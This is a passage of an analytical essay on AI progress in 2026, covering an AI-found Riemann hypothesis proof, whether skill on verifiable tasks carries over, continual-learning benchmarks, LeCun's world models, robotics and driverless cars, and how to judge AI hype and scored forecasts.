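Marcus then compares the proof with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He calls that victory an "absolutely amazing use of brute force" that didn't generalise to much else, although many people had written that it would change the world.

Comparing Claude with Deep Blue doesn't work as a comparison between machines, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about almost any subject. It is more reasonable as a comparison between achievements, because a general system can still owe a particular success to conditions that rarely occur elsewhere. A talented lawyer's win at chess, for example, is not evidence of skill with contracts.

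Mathematicians have used other comparisons from games. In September, Scientific American quoted Tristan Buckmaster calling OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". He meant a turning point, almost the opposite of what Marcus means. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and commentators first took for a mistake.

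Yates's comparison fits the training better. AlphaGo improved partly by playing against itself, with a win or a loss as its reward, and a later system used a similar method to master chess and shogi as well. So learning from verifiable rewards carried over from one game to others. But all of those games had exact rules and a clear winner, so they can't show whether it carries over to work that has neither.

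Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, draws almost the opposite conclusion to Marcus in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. He also answers the common suspicion that AI models solve whichever famous math problems happen to suit them. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, and a week before the proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035.

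Marcus and Yudkowsky both treat work that can be tested as a special case. Marcus thinks most valuable work can't be tested in this way. Yudkowsky thinks that AI able to do testable work is already dangerous, because it could improve AI research and so produce systems without the same limits. He could be right even if Claude itself never learned to do work that is hard to test, such as negotiating a contract.

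### A proof that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede raise a separate objection, about what a proof is for, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They point out that for most of history, mathematicians had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true in order to prove it, and could then share those ideas and build on them. A proof also gives readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves.

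De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation for why such proofs still deserve trust is that someone could turn them into formal proofs, with every step written out. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider whether formal proofs should be the ideal, because a formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why.

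They have a good case about the Riemann proof as it stood in November. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Rubinstein has started a 265-page guide, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but the 22 November draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

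But "empty" is too strong, because the proof settles the question and lets mathematicians use the conclusions of many earlier theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". They can also study the proof and simplify it, as Sernau's group did within five days. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his profession to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", which means explaining results and finding better proofs.

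The objection is about what mathematicians value, so it doesn't show that Claude lacked the ability to find the proof. But it does suggest that Claude's ability to explain proofs may not have kept up with its ability to find them. When Alpöge had Claude write out the argument in ordinary mathematical language, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages. The first theorem began with the observation that a number other than one half is either larger or smaller than one half. Alpöge had only a few days and did not treat this as a serious attempt at exposition, so it is not a fair test of how well Claude can explain a proof. Still, the result is what one would expect from training that rewards correct proofs whether or not people can follow them.

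### Whether the skill carries over

Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who said that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better" or get a company's tax return right. A tax return follows written rules, and software or an accountant can check much of it, but a negotiator may never find out whether a different approach would have brought a better deal.

Some of a model's skill in mathematics may well carry over even to negotiation, because the model uses the same parameters for every task. The habits it picks up from reinforcement learning, such as checking its steps, are also useful in almost any job.

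But a checker also helps after training, by picking out correct answers from many attempts. If a model finds a proof in 1% of independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and Lean will identify one that works. Without a checker, a model that writes a good negotiating strategy 1% of the time is nearly useless, because nobody can tell which ones are good. Unchecked work therefore depends much more on what a model usually does than on its best attempt, which is what a famous proof shows after the failures are thrown away.

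In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. The gap can also grow when much of the progress on verifiable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. If a model's success rate rose from 40% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 20% to 40% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 20 points to 50 even though the success rate on open-ended tasks had doubled.

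An AI research task often has some parts that can be checked, such as whether the code runs, and others that need judgement, such as whether an experiment answers the right question. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

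The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Ease of checking does not seem to fully explain this gap, since engineers can run the code and measure its speed. How much an agent has to know about the company's own systems may also matter.

The overall figure also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. Researchers may choose tasks that suit the agents, which would make the agents look better than they are. Or they may assign harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, in which case the agents have improved more since March than it appears.

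The doubling shows that progress in 2026 extended beyond theorems. Practice on checkable problems may not have caused this wider progress, though, because OpenAI's pretraining also improved a great deal over the same period. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one of two copies of a model extra training on mathematics, then having people judge business plans or essays from both without knowing which copy wrote them. METR's finding that models could not design a useful new test of AI shows that some kinds of judgement were still poor late in the year.

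Protein design is a better example of ability outside mathematics and code. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using its general-purpose models to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, a task usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' summary of a report by Nature's journalists.

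The protein design result is much harder to attribute to Lean, Mathlib or an immediate check on each step. It isn't due to the general-purpose models alone, because specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The result can still be checked, since a protein either binds or doesn't, but only by making the protein and testing it in a laboratory. An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs and discard the failures, although each attempt costs far more than running a proof through Lean.

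## Learning from experience and from the physical world

Developers normally stop changing an LLM's parameters before release, so an LLM that spends two months on a hard math problem ends with the same parameters it started with, whereas a person would become a better mathematician. Several critics think this inability to keep learning follows from how LLMs are designed. They similarly complain that LLMs know the physical world mostly from descriptions, while people learn about it by moving through it.

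### Sutton's case against imitation

In September 2025, Richard Sutton told Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that LLMs mimic people instead of working out what to do. His argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so a system without goals isn't intelligent.
2. Knowledge consists of predictions about what will happen, which experience can confirm or refute.
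3. An LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, and nothing in its training text shows whether saying it was a good idea.
4. An LLM therefore has no way to tell, in ordinary use, whether it has done the right thing, and so nothing to learn from.

The third step describes pretraining well but leaves out much of what developers now do afterwards. In reinforcement learning, they reward a coding agent for making tests pass, which is a goal with consequences in Sutton's sense. When Patel raised the example of olympiad mathematics, Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned".

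The fourth step is harder to answer. Sutton said that LLMs are never surprised, meaning that they don't change when something unexpected happens. This is wrong within a conversation, since a model that gets an error message will usually try something else. But its parameters stay the same, so the next conversation starts without the correction.

Patel asked why an LLM couldn't be the starting point for a system that then learns from experience. Sutton saw no reason in principle why it couldn't, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into that approach. DeepMind's work on Go fits his account. The first AlphaGo began by studying human games, and a successor that learned only by playing itself soon beat it. However, a computer can easily play millions of games of Go, while a trainee accountant can't learn by making mistakes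 at a million real companies. A head start from human text is more useful in fields like accounting, where experience is slow or expensive to gain.

### Workers who get better at the job

Patel (2025) made a more practical argument in June, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to help produce his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but a model did not improve from one session to the next. It could pick up his style after he rewrote a few paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended.

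He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt, then the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next. No student will play well on the first try, however good the instructions become.

The comparison is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. Much office knowledge is easier to write down, which is why companies have manuals, but a summary can still leave out what matters. Patel found that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together because the session summary didn't include the reason for it. In 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do.

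### Byrnes and the missing textbook

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks better notes will not be enough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a forum post from March 2026, he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, who has spent twenty years learning new ways to think about the subject.

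In the discussion below the post, Byrnes imagines training an LLM on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then putting a linear algebra textbook in its input. Byrnes predicts that the LLM could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book. Each idea depends on others, so a sentence about eigenvectors is gibberish to a reader who doesn't yet understand matrix multiplication. The network has a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of all this before it produces a token, and it has to start again with the same parameters for the next one. A student would have the same trouble on the first day, but her brain changes as she studies.

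One commenter replied that a model can write its conclusions down, which makes what its last layer worked out available to its first layer on the next run. The notes might explain a new concept in terms the model already handles well. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more pages of textbook. He is right that writing doesn't remove the limit on each run, but nobody has tested how much a model can do in one run with a well-written explanation.

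The Riemann proof is some evidence against Byrnes. In March, he could cite agreement among mathematicians that LLMs had not produced useful new conceptual frames. By November, Claude had supplied a key idea about theta lifts. But theta lifts were already in the literature, so Claude did not invent a new field.

Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different algorithm, closer to the brain's. He regards the human cortex as a fairly uniform learning system, simple enough for the genome to specify. People with essentially the same brain design went from hunting to building rockets without an outside engineer retraining them for each new task. This is good evidence that a better learning algorithm is possible, but weaker evidence that LLMs can't reach the same abilities in another way, because nobody understands the cortex well enough to say which of its features are necessary.

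Most jobs also require less than Byrnes's test does. A new employee has to learn where the files are, which customers complain and what the manager dislikes, but rarely has to invent a branch of mathematics. Notes might be enough for learning details like these.

### Experiments with memory

Leading models learn within a session. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games as it played them. Researchers have tested whether such learning builds up over a longer series of tasks.

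*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems sequences of related problems in six fields. In one, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system that remembers these details can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the system has learned is out of date.

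To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on each problem:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
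|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notes the model writes itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
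| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |

The gains are real, so a model with frozen parameters can still learn some things from experience. None of the purpose-built memory systems Asawa and colleagues tested was clearly better than keeping the full history, and some were worse and more expensive. They also conclude that keeping the full history beats such systems, but their results support a weaker claim, since Mem0 matched the full history when both used GPT-5.4.

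A gain of 25.4% sounds low partly because no system could reach 100%. In a task about radio signals, the scoring counts transmitters that stay almost entirely silent for the first 30 scans, so even an ideal learner would lose points early on. The more worrying finding is that systems often stuck with early mistakes after feedback had exposed them.

Stored notes can also get worse as a model rewrites them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on 33 tasks that a model could solve without memory. The model's average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of condensing its experience into notes, and 38.5% after ten. Choosing tasks that the model could already solve makes memory look worse than it is, but this can't explain the fall between the first round and the tenth. In other tests, newer models that managed their own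 memory improved at first, then fell back to their starting level or below. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that stored experience helps only if something controls what goes into it.

The most realistic test is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which contains 120 sequences of five office assignments, written by more than 50 professionals. In one sequence, an engineer decides which fixes an old chip design needs, adapts and tests them, then writes a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Given one chance to revise after feedback, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the assignments and completing 28 of the 120 sequences.

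Those figures reflect the difficulty of the office work more than the agents' ability to learn. There was no comparison run in which agents lost their memory between sequences, so nobody can tell how much the memory helped. An agent also fails an assignment if it misses any item on the checklist, and checklists average 27 items. An agent that got each item right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would pass a 27-item checklist only 58% of the time. The grading software agreed with human graders on 96.9% of items, which is good for a single item but leaves room for many wrong verdicts on checklists that long.

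### Retraining on what happens in use

Developers could instead update the parameters regularly. An author of the *AI 2027* scenario, commenting on Patel's essay, expected companies to run new training on data from real work every week, and later every day. Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought models and people differed here in degree. He thought models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He thought a little extra training would probably have solved Patel's transcript problem.

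*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* objects that a monthly update based on users' sessions does not amount to the missing ability. One reason to agree is that pooled data teaches a model what thousands of users have in common, while Patel wanted it to learn what one podcast needs. Separate updates for each user would fix that, but they cost more and risk overwriting older skills. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, makes them cheaper by using a second network to turn a document directly into a small set of parameter changes. Byrnes does not count this as the kind of learning he means. Retraining on real work would at least avoid the closed loop that causes model collapse, because customers' corrections come from outside the model.

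Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated continual learning as a future development. Patel points out that daily updates would undermine safety tests, which companies run on a finished model before release. A company might therefore have a working method but delay using it.

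### LeCun's alternative to predicting every detail

Yann LeCun thinks that a system needs a world model to plan, and that predicting tokens or pixels is a bad way to get one. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no system can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera films a car passing a tree, a pixel predictor has to use some of its capacity on the leaves, whose movement is unpredictable and doesn't affect where the car goes.

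LeCun's design is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a video clip. Training works like this:

1. The software hides part of a clip, for example its last second.
2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into an embedding.
3. A second encoder, usually a slowly updated copy of the first, turns the hidden part into another embedding.
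4. A predictor network uses the first embedding to guess the second.
5. The training software measures the distance between the guess and the real embedding, then adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

Writing x for the visible part and y for the hidden part,

loss = distance between predictor(encoder(x)) and slow encoder(y)

The network doesn't have to reproduce the leaves, so it can omit them from the embedding. It could also give every clip the same embedding, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Updating the second encoder slowly helps prevent this, and some versions also penalise embeddings that vary too little.

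To control a robot, engineers train the predictor to account for the robot's actions as well. The robot receives a picture of the goal, and its software tests many sequences of actions inside the model. The software picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot then carries out the first action in that sequence, looks again and repeats the process.

LeCun's former team at Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%, in laboratories that were not in its training data. Choosing each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated video to predict the results. This supports LeCun's claim that leaving out detail reduces the computation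 needed for planning, but these tasks are much simpler than housework.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised just over $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would begin with fundamental research and that commercial products could take years. LeCun also works on continual learning. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model he helped develop that adjusts its parameters during planning when, for instance, an object weighs less than expected. A frozen LLM can't do this, though nothing in the method prevents engineers from trying something similar with an LLM.

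### Do small errors doom long answers?

LeCun has also argued since 2023 that LLMs are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, then

chance that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and 100 tokens, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
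| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens can't correct them. Reasoning models often write a wrong step, then go back and revise it. If a model makes mistakes at 1% of tokens and later fixes 99% of them, only 0.01% of tokens are left with errors, and the model performs like the bottom row of the table.

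Agents that finish day-long software tasks are strong evidence that most of a model's bad word choices are harmless or get corrected. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens and the agent succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula implies an error rate of about seven per million tokens. Models' actual error rates are far higher than that.

METR's figures don't fit a steady error rate either. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of just under five hours. If its chance of failure per minute were constant, it would have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate for 80% was only 27 minutes. This suggests that failure depends more on whether a task contains something the model can't do than on how many opportunities it has to make a mistake.

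Errors can also do more harm than they would if they were independent. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment, mistakes became more frequent as the puzzle grew. In a business plan, a false assumption early on can spoil everything that follows. The formula still applies to errors that nobody catches.

Small errors also accumulate in world models. If a JEPA system predicts ten steps ahead, each prediction builds on the last. The robot limits these errors by observing its surroundings again after every action, much as a coding agent does by running its tests.

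### How much data a child needs

Children learn language from far fewer words than LLMs do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many.

LeCun compares raw data instead. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second, the child has taken in

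16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Llama 3's training text is about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this measure the child has received about twice as much data as the model. LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough for human-level AI, because so much of what people know comes through the senses.

The estimate is very rough. An earlier version by LeCun assumed ten times as much data per nerve fibre. Most of the bytes are also redundant, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind still learn to talk and reason, so general intelligence can't depend on data from the optic nerve, though these children learn from touch, sound and movement.

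The comparison leaves out the head start that children get from evolution. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far too few to specify every connection in the brain. But it can specify useful tendencies, such as paying attention to faces and expecting objects to persist, which natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. An LLM starts with random parameters, so it has to learn in training some of what a child inherits.

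LLMs use only part of their training text to learn language. On some language tests, the best entries in the first BabyLM contest beat models trained on trillions of words. LLMs use much of the remaining text to learn facts about law, chemistry and other subjects that no child knows. Even so, nobody has trained a model with a child's general competence on the amount of data a child gets. That is a serious shortfall under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it is irrelevant under the economic definition.

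### Household robots and driverless cars

Robots built on language models can work, which is some evidence against LeCun's view. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a system built on a model that had learned from images and text. It controlled a robot with arms and wheels that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training showed that kind of robot doing housework, so most of what π0.5 learned must have carried over from other data.

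In November 2025, the company released a version that also learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections. This training more than doubled its speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures, and the new version could fold laundry in a real home. The result partly supports both sides of Sutton's argument with Patel. Practice improved the model a great deal, as Sutton would expect, but the model had first learned by imitating people.

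Neither system learned a new chore from an afternoon's demonstration, the way a teenager can. Another company, 1X, began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot NEO in October 2025, and planned to have employees operate the robot remotely for chores it hadn't mastered. These results are a year or more old, so household robots can probably do more now.

Driverless cars are much further along. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. But on 11 November California barred them from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were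 holding back traffic, where a new human driver would probably have understood why the police were there.

LeCun is right that people learn quickly, but his example of a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has already spent watching things move. The teenager is also not yet a very good driver. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as those aged 20 and over. Waymo's cars learned more slowly and needed far more data and engineering, but they became safer than human drivers in the places they serve.

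Waymo's record provides little evidence about LLMs, because its cars rely on specialised software, detailed maps and laser sensors. It does show that a machine can become very good at a physical skill without being generally intelligent.

### Whether AGI needs a body

Nobody thinks Stephen Hawking lost his general intelligence when he lost the use of his hands. If a disembodied AI could do everything Hawking could do in his later years, it would be odd to deny that it was generally intelligent just because it couldn't do physical tasks such as making a bed. The psychometric definition also leaves out motor skills.

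But Hawking did understand what would happen if someone pulled the bottom book out of a stack. That kind of physical reasoning is part of ordinary human thought, and a text-only system that lacked it would fall short even in desk work such as judging whether a builder's plan was safe. Testers can check for it with pictures and questions, without building a robot. Models' frequent mistakes about position and direction in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that physical reasoning is still a weakness.

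Physical ability matters more under OpenAI's economic definition, because nursing, construction, cooking and cleaning are all economically valuable work. A system that can't do any of these jobs is less likely to outperform people at "most" such work. OpenAI could leave physical work out of the definition, but a claim to have reached AGI would then cover less than its charter describes.

The ability to learn is harder to leave out of the requirements for AGI than the ability to move. People can usually learn to control an unfamiliar remote-operated robot within hours, and Byrnes expects a real AGI to do the same without a new engineering project. Such a system would not need built-in physical skills, because it could learn them once it had a body. A system that needed months of specially collected data for each new machine would have the same trouble with a new kind of office job.

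## What hype is, and whose predictions have held up

AI companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars partly on forecasts that abilities such as continual learning, and eventually AGI, will arrive within a few years. Critics call these forecasts hype, and defenders answer by listing the critics' failed predictions. Judging this dispute requires a definition of hype that does not depend on who turned out to be right.

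A claim is hype if it is stronger than the evidence for it at the time, whatever happens later. If a company tests a drug on ten patients and announces that it will certainly cure the disease, the announcement is hype even if the drug later works. But a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not hyped anything just because the day stays dry.

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines hype more strictly, as any claim about an AI system's performance or abilities that neither sound experiments nor proven theory support. The experiments must be reproducible, and their results must hold outside the laboratory and be described exactly. The definition works well for claims about existing systems but badly for forecasts. No experiment can demonstrate what AI will do in 2030, so even a cautious forecast could count as hype.

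People use the word for at least four things, which need different tests:

- Exaggerated results overstate what a system has done. Other researchers can check them by repeating the experiment.
- Overconfident forecasts overstate what a system will do, or how soon. They can be scored if they come with a deadline and, ideally, a probability.
- Loaded vocabulary makes a result sound like more than it is. Thais's example is saying that a model "understands language" when it got a high score on a multiple-choice test. A reader can put the plain description back and see whether the claim is still impressive.
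- Inflated valuations are share prices that only make sense if future profits are much higher than the evidence suggests.

Thais blames researchers as well as the press. Funders expect quick results, so researchers have a reason to exaggerate how new and fast their work is and to play down its problems. She calls self-driving cars perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology. Elon Musk described self-driving as almost "a solved problem" in 2015, and Jensen Huang said in 2017 that the industry could achieve it "right now". Both claims were far too early. Critics of hype can also claim more than the evidence supports. Thais wrote that only a handful of prototypes had been tested on public roads, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

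### AGI as a promise

Sociologists of technology are less interested in whether a promise is true than in what it does for the people who make it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype, which creates a rush to invest and then fades, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. The argument goes roughly like this:

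1. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, when it will arrive or what it will be worth.
2. This vagueness helps its promoters, because different investors can imagine different benefits, and a promoter can redefine the goal after a disappointment.
3. Venture capitalists accept years of losses in exchange for a chance of enormous growth, so a story about the distant future can be enough to attract their money.
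4. The money and attention make the story more believable, which attracts more of both.

This helps explain why a company might announce the "AGI era" without saying which definition its product has met, but it does not show that AGI is a fiction. Belsunces Gonçalves says at the outset that AGI lacks "technical feasibility", which is what the critics and the labs disagree about. Investors also financed railways and the internet on grand stories about the future, and both technologies worked. To show that deep hype signals an empty promise, one would have to compare failed promises with fulfilled ones.

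The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, is more concerned with policy. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because almost any harm or expense looks small beside a machine that could solve every problem. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that AI was more likely than people to solve climate change. The institute also thinks that warnings about AI destroying humanity help the industry by making its products seem all-powerful. It compares the present with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars without getting the general advances in AI it had hoped for.

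These are good reasons to ask who benefits from a forecast, but a forecast that benefits its author can still be right. The institute also overstates its case when it writes that AI firms constantly say AGI is "months or weeks away". The two sources it cites, a blog post by Sam Altman and a Microsoft paper about GPT-4, give no such date. The same chapter also cites Demis Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years.

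Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. She says it began as a marketing term that John McCarthy and his colleagues used in the 1950s to present several unrelated research projects to a funder as one. People now apply it to protein prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots. She thinks the shared name makes these separate systems, each built for its own purpose, look like one flexible machine.

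She is right about the word "AI". Waymo's safety record, for example, is sometimes presented as a success for "AI" in general, though it provides little evidence about LLMs. But her point about separate systems applies less and less to LLMs. A single model now translates, writes software and answers questions about pictures, and OpenAI's general-purpose models have helped design proteins. Assessing a claim about "AI" therefore requires knowing which system it refers to and how much that system can do.

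### From the first step to the final goal

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts:

- Success on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
- Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines.
- Words such as "learn" and "understand" mean the same thing for a program as for a person.
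- Intelligence is located entirely in the brain, so a body is unnecessary.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first of these the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but it can't climb higher than the top of the tree.

The comparison is a good warning against treating the Riemann proof as evidence that AGI must be close, since nobody knows how much of the distance remains. But it assumes that the method will soon stop working, which can be checked against progress so far. Chess programs kept getting better at chess without learning to do anything else, whereas LLMs went from unreliable arithmetic to original proofs while also improving at software and many other tasks. The method therefore seems able to go further than critics expected,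 although it may still have a limit.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating a first failure as a permanent limit, as Bender and Koller did with GPT-2's arithmetic.

### Dated predictions from both sides

Several of the best-known sceptical predictions are bets. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered Musk a bet that AI would not be able to do at least three of five tasks in 2029. The tasks included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. When Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus recalled his bet with Brundage about ten tasks, which they had agreed on in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and a different Marcus, defines a crash as meeting at least two of three conditions: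 annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion in one quarter at Nvidia.

Gary Marcus made his main financial forecast in August 2023, warning in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* that the revenue to justify the industry's valuations "might never come". He also reported that Dario Amodei expected AGI in two to three years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has graded its own early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

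| Claim | Date | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AGI in two to three years, as Marcus reported it | August 2023 | August 2026 | Disputed, because it depends on the definition |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | April 2024 | About the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | January 2025 | None | Impossible to score |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Wrong by the deadline; Anthropic reported over 90% of its own code a year later |
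| Hassabis: AI matches people at any task in five to ten years | March 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Slightly too low, at about $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: the length of coding tasks AI can do grows at a stated pace | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Between 66% and 104% of the predicted pace, depending on which version of the forecast one uses |
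| Marcus and Wadhwa: AI cannot do three of five tasks | 2022 | 2029 | Open |
| Marcus: generative AI's revenue "might never come" | August 2023 | None | Revenue came, but lasting profits are unproven |
| Marcus: AI does fewer than eight of ten tasks | Late 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Remmelt: the AI market crashes | 2025 | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the thresholds |
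| Marcus: the OpenAI–Oracle deal marks "peak bubble" | September 2025 | None | Right about Oracle's shares, too early for the market |
| AI Futures Project: AI that can replace the best human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027 | November 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |

Some of these outcomes depend on wording that later reports dropped. In an August 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said that within two or three years a model *could* seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. That is a much weaker claim than a prediction of AGI, and it has held up. Marcus's "might never come" was also only a warning. He thought it would be "mighty speculative" to expect a thousandfold increase from revenues in the hundreds of millions. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic alone takes in about $68 billion a year, so the industry has already achieved much of that increase.

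The terms of a bet can also be misleading. If Marcus loses to Brundage, he gives $2,000 to charity, but if he wins, Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus needed to be only about 9% sure of winning to come out ahead on average, while Brundage needed to be about 91% sure. Early forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance. The same page listed a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's earlier five tasks before 2030, which would lose him the bet he offered Musk.

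### Amodei's 90%

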